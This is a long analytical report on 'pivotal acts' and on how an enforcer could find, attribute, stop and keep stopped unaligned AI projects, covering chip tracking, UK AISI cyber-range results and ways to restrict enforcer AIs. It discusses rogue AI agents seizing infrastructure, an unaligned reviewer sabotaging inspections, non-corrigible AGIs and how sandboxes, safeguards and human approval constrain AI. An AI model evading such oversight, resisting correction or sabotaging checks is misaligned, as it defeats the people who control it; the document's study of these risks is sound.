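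In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects early powerful AIs to carry out impressive projects by training on small tasks with quick feedback and combining those skills in large collaborations, which would at first include many people. No single system would then need to go straight from small training tasks to developing nanotechnology, and people could check the work along the way. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky doubts that people could check an AI's plan for a pivotal act. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field.

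Ordinary research may be a poor guide here, because an engineer who submits a bridge design is seldom trying to trick the person checking it, while an unaligned AI might be. Even so, splitting a project into small pieces that people can inspect would make it harder for the AI to hide anything. Yudkowsky's point about practice is also weaker if nobody asks the AI to do the whole task at once.

The least secure premise is that people could carry out a pivotal act now if it were easy. It implies that an AI weak enough to be safe would contribute nothing that determined people couldn't do without it.

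People sometimes can't do a job because there is too much of it. A million copies of a fairly dull AI could read every shipping record and electricity bill in the world within days. Each copy would do only what a clerk could do, but no government could hire a million more clerks. So a weak AI could make possible a job that people can't do now. Yudkowsky could reply that developers in hiding would have a million dull AIs too, or that a million cooperating copies are no longer a weak system. Those are good replies, but they concern particular cases and don't show that a weak pivotal act is impossible.

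People may also be able to do something and choose not to. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Governments could attempt this without superhuman AI. If such a ban is feasible, the world today lacks the will to impose it, and a persuasive demonstration of danger could create that will without a powerful AI overpowering anyone. Yudkowsky's old example of a feeble act was deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public understanding of science. That would have been feeble, but it is little evidence about whether a frightening accident or a convincing experiment would change governments' minds.

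Yudkowsky's remaining evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. This is some reason to think none exists, but we would also expect it if the search was small and mostly considered acts by a single developer using a single AI. His argument is strongest against acts of that kind. It is much weaker against ordinary governments using many limited AIs, although their actions probably wouldn't count as pivotal under Arbital's definition, because each government would be one influence among many.

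### Other acts people have suggested

Arbital treats the choice of act as the central question in designing a limited AI. The aim is to find an act that an AI could perform while being able to do little else, which would make the AI much safer to build. The candidates below require very different abilities.

| Act | What the AI would have to do | What else would have to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
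| Burn all GPUs | Build nanomachines that find and destroy one kind of chip everywhere | The machines harm nothing else, and nobody can build a dangerous AI on other chips |
| Run copies of human researchers at high speed | Invent a way to scan brains and run them accurately on computers | The copies stay sane and trustworthy, and they can solve alignment given enough time |
| Make some people much more intelligent | Discover how to raise human ability well above today's best | The method works before rivals finish their AIs, and the people use their abilities well |
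| Speed up alignment research | Produce good safety research faster than people can | People can recognise good research, and careless developers adopt it |

The brain copies, which researchers call *whole-brain emulations*, are the most fully worked out of these. In Arbital's version, the developers forbid their AI to model human minds in any detail, but it can still design and build molecular machines. They tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them with as little error as possible, then use the device to run copies of fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed.

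At that speed the copies would live through about 27 years in one day and finish a century of research in less than four days. Arbital says that this would neither save nor destroy the world by itself, because the researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. It counts as pivotal because it changes the odds so much. Instead of racing everyone else at equal speed, the same fifty people would have almost two centuries to check their work for every week their rivals had.

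The main attraction of this proposal is that it shifts much of the trust from an AI to people. The copies would have human values from the start, and other researchers would already know the people copied. Some supporters have suggested running thousands of emulations that would also monitor AI projects around the world and intervene in particular ones before they became dangerous, which would avoid destroying property on a huge scale. This would give a lot of power to a few people who think thousands of times faster than anyone in a court or government trying to supervise them. The proposal also assumes that they would stay sane, but nobody knows how a person would cope with centuries of isolation in a computer.

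Emulations don't avoid the need for a powerful AI either. An AI that can build the scanner has permission to use molecular technology, which Yudkowsky counts as operating in a dangerous domain. Arbital also lists a very detailed scan of a human brain among its possible catastrophes, because the scan might reveal the brain's basic algorithms and let somebody quickly build an unaligned AI based on them. If emulation technology leaked early, it could speed up the development of unaligned AI.

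Faster alignment research needs no new physical technology, and the separate wiki that excludes theorem proving includes it as a candidate. To meet the wiki's standard, though, the AI must make progress faster than people can on the full alignment problem, which means aligning highly capable AIs as well as limited ones. That would require judgement about a subject in which experts still disagree over what counts as progress. A developer who ignored today's safety advice could also ignore better advice, unless the new methods were easy to adopt or made the AI more useful.

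### Does safety need a single act?

Some alignment researchers would prefer to drop the term "pivotal act" because they think it creates a false gap between a few decisive actions and everything else, and encourages people to dream up heroic deeds. They compare the problem to nuclear safety. Engineers make a power station safe by changing many things throughout the plant and adding layers of defence, so that a fault in one place doesn't spread. Firefighters may occasionally save a reactor, but most of its safety comes from these other measures. On this view, researchers should look for changes in incentives that gradually move the whole industry. For instance, aligned AIs may turn out to perform better, which would give companies a commercial reason to want alignment.

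Defenders of the term answer that AGI is a new kind of event, and that rules of thumb from other complex systems would give no warning if AGI were an exception to them. They see no smooth path to safety without some large, deliberate step. They also value the term because it forces people to be concrete. Someone can list many helpful-sounding measures without noticing that even all of them together would not end the acute risk period.

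Suppose a campaign persuades a fifth of the remaining careless developers to take safety seriously each year. If there were 50 at the start, about five would be left after ten years. People disagree about how much this would reduce the risk. The campaign would remove nearly nine-tenths of it if risk is proportional to the number of careless developers, but would mainly delay the catastrophe if one such developer is enough to end the world.

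Nuclear engineers would respond by adding layers of safeguards. If five independent safeguards each stopped 80% of dangerous projects, only one project in 3,125 would get past them all. But the safeguards may not be independent, because a superhuman AI or a single shortage of political will might defeat several at once. The case for layers therefore depends partly on whether the dangerous AI would be smart enough to do that. People who expect a sudden jump to such an AI tend to want a pivotal act, while people who expect gradual progress tend to trust the layers.

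Some researchers take a middle position. They agree that anyone proposing a plan should explain how it would end the acute risk period, but they don't think a single act has to end it. This requirement seems the most useful part of the idea to keep, because it rules out plans that are merely encouraging and leaves open whether small changes could add up to enough.

Even someone who thinks the world probably won't need a pivotal act has a reason to let others discuss it. If there is a 10% chance that the world will need one, making the subject taboo would leave people badly prepared for that case. Critch worries that a laboratory that intends such an act will frighten everyone else. This is a serious objection, but it applies more to laboratories that plan to carry out a pivotal act than to scholars who compare the options.

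### Christiano's alternative

Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thinks aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period in more ordinary ways. They can advance alignment research, which makes later systems safer, and demonstrate the risks of unaligned AI convincingly enough to change what companies and governments do. They can also use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively, such as badly protected computers it could take over or profitable inventions that nobody has made yet. If aligned AIs had already secured the computers and made the inventions, a new unaligned AI would find few easy gains.

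In this scenario, aligned AIs would run factories, write software, manage defences and help enforce agreements, and no single step would have to be decisive. People would keep control because the aligned AIs would be about as capable as any unaligned ones and be backed by far more resources. This requires alignment methods that don't make an AI much weaker than its unaligned competitors. Yudkowsky is much more doubtful that such methods will exist in time.

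Christiano also objects to the power that pivotal acts would require. A laboratory strong enough to limit everyone's access to powerful computers would be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks one would need extreme confidence about politics to prefer a pivotal act to ordinary policy work. He concedes that success through policy would be unusual by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival.

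His own pessimism makes part of this plan harder to believe. In the same essay he writes that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he thought it a coin toss whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. A convincing demonstration of risk does little good if governments respond badly. The plan might then have to rely mostly on the research and the free energy.

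Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that friendly AGIs would fail to hold off hostile ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, as with an engineered pandemic, which might be far easier to release than to stop. People may also not trust their good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He suggests that the only feasible answer may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that are not *corrigible*, meaning that people could not correct them or switch them off.

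This is a good reply to the hope that aligned AIs need only keep pace, because equal ability doesn't help much if attackers have a large advantage. Christiano's free energy argument partly answers it, since an attacker has a harder time building anything terrible if there are no spare computers to seize or unguarded systems to enter. But releasing a pathogen doesn't take explosive growth, and Byrnes seems to have the stronger case on that kind of attack. Governments would have to restrict the dangerous materials, as they already try to do, and might need to restrict some AIs too.

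The answer may depend more on how quickly AI improves than on definitions. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AIs would help with research well before they became catastrophically dangerous, and that they would improve themselves by doing research much as people do. If AI instead goes from useful to overwhelming in one jump, aligned systems will have little time to use up the free energy, and the first developer to make the jump will face the choice Yudkowsky describes. Events since 2022 have fit Christiano's prediction fairly well. Anthropic's researchers already believe that AI has made them much more productive, and no AI has overpowered humanity. But their estimates cover both capabilities and safety research, and gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

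Someone may attempt a pivotal act whether or not the world needs one. Herd thinks that whoever attacks first probably wins. After discussion with readers, he added a prediction to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before AGIs able to improve themselves spread, even if the attempt is risky. If he is right, fear of what other owners might do could lead a group to act before it had shown that its AI was safe enough for the job.

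## What would enforcement consist of, step by step?

Whether it acts once or in many small steps, an enforcer has to find the projects that could build an unaligned AI, establish who runs them and whether they are dangerous, stop them, and keep them from starting again. Finding, attributing and stopping make up *E* in the timing condition. Preventing a restart, or holding, has no natural end.

A pivotal act can skip some of these steps. An AI that burned every GPU in the world wouldn't need to know who owned them, because it would destroy a film studio's GPUs along with a secret laboratory's. Any plan that leaves most people's computers alone requires distinguishing dangerous projects from harmless ones, which takes much more information.

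| Task | What the enforcer needs to start with | What an AI could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, informers | Reads far more of this than human analysts can, and matches weak clues |
| Attributing | Ownership records, intelligence reports, ideally the project's own code | Traces owners, and judges what a project is building |
| Stopping | Legal authority, physical access or a way into the project's network | Plans and carries out network attacks |
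| Holding | Control of new chips and continued watch over old ones | Keeps watch for years, and notices when a stopped team starts again |

### Finding the projects

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how small a site can be before outsiders can no longer recognise it. They measured sites in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI developers have bought in large numbers.

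| Size of site | Power | What someone outside would see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten set their limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents partly because of a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres from above. In its test, the program found every site over 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. That is a thin basis for a limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it is a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The reasoning still seems sound, because a building below that size has no unusual feature to spot.

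Electricity records have the same problem. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. A 10-megawatt load could also be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, but inspectors could rule those out. A 0.1-megawatt site looks like any of several million ordinary businesses. Suppose an AI searched three million such customers for ten hidden sites and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand. Even if it found all ten, investigators would also have to visit 3,000 false leads, about 300 for each real site.

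The enforcer could track the chips instead. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but it looked only for large sites and has located the buildings that house just 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If owners were actively hiding their chips, they would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Their analysis excludes gaming cards and ordinary processors.

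An agency could also look for secret projects by tracking researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. An agency could keep a list of them and notice when someone changed jobs or vanished from public view. Scher, who works on technical governance at MIRI, puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to detect secret projects. He suggests offering informants and their families asylum, and paying rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

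Scher also co-wrote a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because governments would sign such a treaty only when many people were already worried about AI. This is plausible for a treaty but much less so for a company that appointed itself enforcer, since a Chinese or French engineer would have little reason to inform on colleagues to benefit an American competitor.

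Data traffic might reveal a project that splits its training among several buildings, because the buildings have to exchange results. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could spread a large run across smaller data centres, none of which would look suspicious on its own. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less traffic between sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that checks focused on specialised AI chips would lose their value if thousands of ordinary consumer devices could train a model together.

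Research is the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But he notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need a bigger site to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

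Finding unaligned AI projects depends more on having many copies of an AI than on having a very capable one. A more capable AI might combine faint clues that people would miss, but it can't find clues that aren't in the data. To do much better, it would need more data, and getting it by breaking into the computers of power companies and chip dealers, for instance, would take hacking skills.

### Working out who runs them, and what they are for

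In 2025 RAND ran an exercise on what happens when decision-makers don't know who is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", each with different players. In each session, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

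The scenario has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend. In the second, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that these agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

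The players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess would have ruled out the right response. They found a few steps worth taking in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

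The sessions are evidence of how policy analysts and officials reason, but only weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. The players took the American side in every session. The designers deliberately did not identify the culprit in the first turn, so it isn't surprising that the players discussed who it was. The conflict between their preferred responses is more informative, because they might have settled on one cautious plan that suited every suspect.

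An enforcer would face a similar choice before anyone had attacked. Suppose it finds 50,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse. If a company is hiding them from the tax authorities, the police can deal with it. If they belong to a nuclear-armed government, disabling them might start a war. If an escaped AI is renting them under a false name, their owner may be glad to help. A rival who knew that the enforcer acted on its judgement of who controlled the chips might plant evidence to get another's project shut down.

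Knowing the owner doesn't settle whether a project is dangerous, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers. From outside the building, investigators may be able to tell training from running by how the power draw changes over time, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that a state in control of its own data centres could blur the difference. For inspections inside the building, Scher proposes that AI systems read the project's code and experiment logs and report only findings that matter for compliance, which would protect trade secrets. He also proposes testing a project's models for gains in ability that its declared work doesn't explain.

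Both proposals assume that inspectors will be allowed in. Without that consent, the enforcer has to steal evidence or guess which projects are dangerous. The less evidence it requires before attacking, the fewer dangerous projects it will miss, but the more harmless ones it will attack.

The AI needs better judgement for inspection than it did for finding. Programmers already use AI to check code for errors and security holes, and developers could probably adapt those tools to look for known forbidden methods. Recognising that an unfamiliar method is dangerous is closer to the work of a leading AI researcher. Scher adds that the reviewing AI must be hard to trick and must not sabotage the inspection. An unaligned reviewer could pass a dangerous project as safe, leaving everyone more confident than if nobody had inspected it.

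### Stopping them

A government needs very little AI to stop a project on its own territory, because it can send police or order the power company to cut the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the dependable last resort for any site under inspection, because the operator can cut power to all its chips at a single point. But RAND's players doubted that the US government could switch off selected robots, vehicles and industrial systems across the country, and they thought it would need help from the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones.

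If a hostile government protects the project, the enforcer can only use persuasion, force or covert attack. Military planners have long experience with force, but whether AI could carry out a covert attack is a new question. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI builds simulated company networks, gives an AI model a starting point and a goal, and lets it work without human help.

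| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
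| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it and averaged 22 steps across ten attempts. The next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had doubled the success rate and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

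These networks were small and undefended, and the models began with a foothold inside. AISI then built a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

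In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had put the doubling time at eight months. AISI also found, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, that performance kept rising as it let models use more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. An enforcer with plenty of chips could therefore expect better performance from the same model than these tests show.

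None of this shows that an AI could disable a state's data centre. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as an enforcer presumably would. However, Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models direct access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to work their way into. Help Net Security reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team.

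AISI counted a run as a success when the model gained administrative control of one part of a network, but an enforcer has to make a project stop. The project's owners could disconnect their machines, restore their work from backups and carry on, and a government that expected trouble might keep its most important computers off outside networks. In one respect, the test may be closer to a secret project than to an ordinary company, because Zero Energy didn't rely on outside cloud services as most companies do. AISI considered this unusual, but a secret laboratory might avoid those services too.

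Repeated attempts also carry much less risk on a test network. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, if the tries are independent. Against a real target, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders, who will then look for more. Even twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 78%. If that were the rate at each of ten sites, the chance of disabling all ten at the first attempt would be about 8%.

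Defenders will have such models too. The National Cyber Security Centre expects AI with abilities comparable to Astra's to be freely available to download during 2027, because open models trail the best ones by four to six months. A forbidden project could use one to look for its own weaknesses. Stopping a defended project by network attack therefore seems to need an AI clearly better than the defenders' AI. A failed attack on a government would also reveal the enforcer. Some strategists want states to deter one another by threatening such sabotage, so an enforcer would have to consider how each government would respond.

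### Keeping them stopped

If the attack destroys a site with 100,000 chips, the enforcer has removed half a percent of the roughly 20 million such chips in the world. The owner may be able to buy replacements or move chips from elsewhere. Its engineers still know what they did, and copies of their code and half-trained models probably exist in other places. This is the rebuilding objection, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's GPU-burning machines, which would have to keep destroying new chips for as long as factories could make them.

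The best answer is to control the supply of new chips, since very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production if that failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today. If no new chips could reach outsiders, the enforcer would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the beginning.

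This works only if the enforcer has authority over the chip factories, so a company could not do it alone. The enforcer would probably need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan to agree, and China to accept the same controls on its own chip industry.

Controlling the supply also doesn't deal with chips that are already hidden, which become more useful every year as training takes less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about six times a year, but its range, from no improvement to fifty times, is so wide that it rules out very little. For the most advanced models, it estimates about nine times a year.

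To see what this does to a ban, suppose that governments forbid any training run of more than 10^27 operations, the highest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Let the amount of computing needed for the same result fall by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years a project can get the same result with

10^27 / *r*^*t*

operations. If the fall is threefold, then after four years it needs 10^27 / 81, or about 1.2 × 10^25. The table also shows how many chips that means for a run of 100 days, assuming that each H100 manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. On that assumption a run of 10^27 operations takes about 230,000 chips today.

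| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed after 2 years | After 4 years | H100s needed for a 100-day run after 4 years | Time until the run fits on 10,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 14,500 | 4.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 180 | 1.8 years |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 35 | 1.4 years |

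A run that takes 230,000 chips needs an enormous building with its own power arrangements. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could pick out a 2,900-chip site from above, and 180 chips would fill little more than a couple of shipping containers. The enforcer has about three years before dangerous projects become too small to spot if progress is threefold, and less than two if it is sixfold. A project could hide sooner by running for a year instead of 100 days, which cuts the number of chips it needs by almost three-quarters. Newer chips also fit the same computing power into less space.

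Algorithmic progress may not follow a smooth curve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate had put ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7 times a year, but in very small training runs the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Those runs are billions of times smaller than the ones an enforcer would worry about, so they give little reason to relax. Nearly three-quarters of the measured progress at 2023 scales, on a logarithmic measure, came from a single design change, the move to the transformer that underlies today's language models. The next four years might therefore bring little change, or another jump that makes the limit obsolete in a few months.

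If governments left the limit at 10^27 operations, then after four years of threefold progress a year, a developer could legally train a model that would take 8 × 10^28 operations today. Governments could lower the limit every year to keep pace. Scher's draft treaty starts much lower, banning runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. On the same assumptions, 10^24 is a 100-day run on about 230 chips, which is too small to spot from a satellite. A limit that low would only work if nearly all chips were already in monitored buildings.

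They could also try to slow the research. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress would slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would pursue the best ideas first. Suppose the ban meant that the number of chips needed for a dangerous run fell by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of 3. Such a run would still need about 46,000 chips after four years, and the number would drop below 10,000 only after nearly eight. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a ban on human researchers will achieve less, since copies of a small model on ordinary computers are harder to find than people.

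Some projects that evade enforcement may be too small to matter. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so an enforcer that kept building bigger systems would stay far ahead of a project small enough to hide in a shipping container. Christiano's hope that aligned AIs can outmatch unaligned ones applies most easily to this case, though Byrnes's worry about engineered pathogens would remain.

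Holding also has to succeed every year. An enforcer with a 98% chance of catching every dangerous project in a given year has an 82% chance of catching them all for ten years and a 36% chance for fifty. Goertzel's AI Nanny was supposed to last for up to two hundred years. The daily work of holding is no harder for the AI than finding, but the AI has to keep doing it without drifting from its instructions, while the projects it looks for get smaller and its owners may change.

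### Which task is hardest?

Stopping the projects is probably the hardest task in the first months if any of them belongs to a nuclear-armed state that won't give it up. It is also the task where a more capable AI helps most, and AISI's results suggest that AI is quickly becoming more able to help with it.

Keeping projects stopped gets harder over several years, because the enforcer has to keep finding them as they shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect detection of hidden computing power to fail before control of the chip supply or inspection of known sites does. More intelligence helps less here than with stopping projects in the first place, since a small hidden site gives off few signs for even a brilliant analyst to read. An enforcer that plans to last would gain more from controlling the chip factories early and slowing research into more efficient training than from an AI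 that is better at breaking into networks. Both measures depend mainly on government authority.

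## Could a capability-restricted AI do the enforcing?

Finding, attributing, stopping and holding need different abilities, so an enforcer might manage with an AI whose developers had deliberately limited its capabilities. This could make the timing condition, *S* + *E* < *L*, easier to meet. A less capable AI needs less safety work before people can trust it, which shortens *S*. But it may also take longer to find and stop other projects, which lengthens *E*. Restriction helps only if it shortens *S* by more than it lengthens *E*.

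If Yudkowsky is right that no weak pivotal act exists, a capability-restricted AI could not do the enforcing alone. It is less clear whether one could do it with people and governments sharing the work, and the answer depends on which capabilities its developers have restricted.

### Three ways to restrict an AI

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay against building AGI, sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and high capability. It uses "Tool AI" for any system that lacks at least one of these. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else. A small language model is general but not very capable. AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at the board game Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and a system with all three is a full AGI. The chapter warns that tools are not necessarily safe, and gives a chainsaw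 as an example.

An AI that isn't good at anything would be of little use to an enforcer, so its developers would have to restrict it in other ways. They could make it narrow, reduce its autonomy, or do what AI companies mostly do now and surround a strong, general model with safeguards. Companies train the model to refuse some requests, add *classifiers* (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), and run it in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment that it isn't supposed to be able to leave.

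Building a narrow AI and adding safeguards to a strong one differ most when something goes wrong. Someone who steals the narrow AI gets only a narrow tool, while someone who steals the strong model gets all of its abilities, because safeguards hide abilities without removing them. *Engineering the future* points out that people can usually remove the safety measures from a model once its developer has released it openly.

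| Task | Narrow AI | Strong AI that needs human approval | Strong AI behind safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Yes, for the kinds of clue it has learned | Yes, if enough people check its leads | Yes |
| Attributing | Traces owners and recognises known forbidden methods, but may miss new ones | Yes, with people making the final judgement | Yes, if its reports are honest |
| Stopping | Mostly helps police and soldiers | Slowly, which is a handicap against a fast defender | Only with the safeguards against hacking switched off |
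| Holding | Yes, with retraining as hidden projects change | Yes, but it needs reliable staff for decades | Yes, for as long as the safeguards last |

Narrow AI can do useful enforcement work, such as recognising data centres from above, but it is less suited to stopping a defended project by network attack. The models that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, were general-purpose language models, and AISI gave them only an objective. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. Someone could try to train a model on computer security alone, but it would probably need most of the same general reasoning. Restricting an enforcer to narrow AI therefore limits it most in network attacks, where a better AI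 would help it most.

Human approval is a more flexible restriction, but it is slow, and the defenders' AI might not have to wait for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If nine-tenths of this was the model rereading its own notes, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading the rest at 250 words a minute would need about 365 hours, or nine working weeks, to follow an attack that took 15.4 hours. People could approve only the important steps, such as entering a new machine, but then they would rely on the AI to tell them which steps were important.

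*Engineering the future* proposes a stronger kind of limit, in which people make the key decisions. Where an AI does act by itself, its makers should be able to quantify the chance that it will exceed its permitted scope and justify their estimate. The chapter expresses the hope that mathematical proofs will one day provide this justification, for example by showing that people can always shut a program down. Today such proofs work for quite short programs and simple properties.

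Proofs would help an enforcer less than they would help most users of AI. Programmers might prove that a wrapper around an AI blocks every connection to an address that isn't on a list. But an AI that is breaking into a hidden project has to pass through machines that nobody has listed. A proof also couldn't establish that the list was right, or that a server on it wasn't also running a hospital's systems.

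Companies already use safeguards on strong commercial models. OpenAI writes in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the public versions of the Astra models have guardrails against cyberattacks. The public GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would give the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

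This kind of restriction protects against misuse by the model's customers. An enforcer would be one of the few customers with full access, so its AI would be a strong model without the most important safeguard. The enforcer could still monitor the AI but couldn't confine it to a sandbox, because the AI would need to reach outside to attack other people's computers.

Limiting access to the unrestricted AI would still reduce how much an enforcer had to trust it. The enforcer could use restricted copies to find projects and a few heavily supervised, unrestricted copies to attack them. If the model had a fault, fewer copies could then do serious harm.

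### A powerful AI that mustn't improve itself

Goertzel's AI Nanny would be powerful, but its designers would limit how much more powerful it could become. He imagined it being about as far above humans as humans are above apes, a gap he considered mild. He would connect it to surveillance systems worldwide and give it control of a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. It could do all four enforcement tasks by itself.

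Goertzel would limit the AI through its goals, with strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would be told to prevent any technology that threatened its other goals, to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would strongly avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also listen to thoughtful people who said it had misunderstood its instructions.

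Goertzel's Nanny is autonomous, general and highly capable, so it isn't a Tool AI. The bar on self-improvement limits how dangerous it may become but does little about how dangerous it is when it is first switched on. Goertzel thinks a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that keeps good goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and he is probably right. The Nanny's builders would have to get the goals right in only one system, whose abilities stayed roughly fixed, but they would still have to do so before giving it control of the world's robots.

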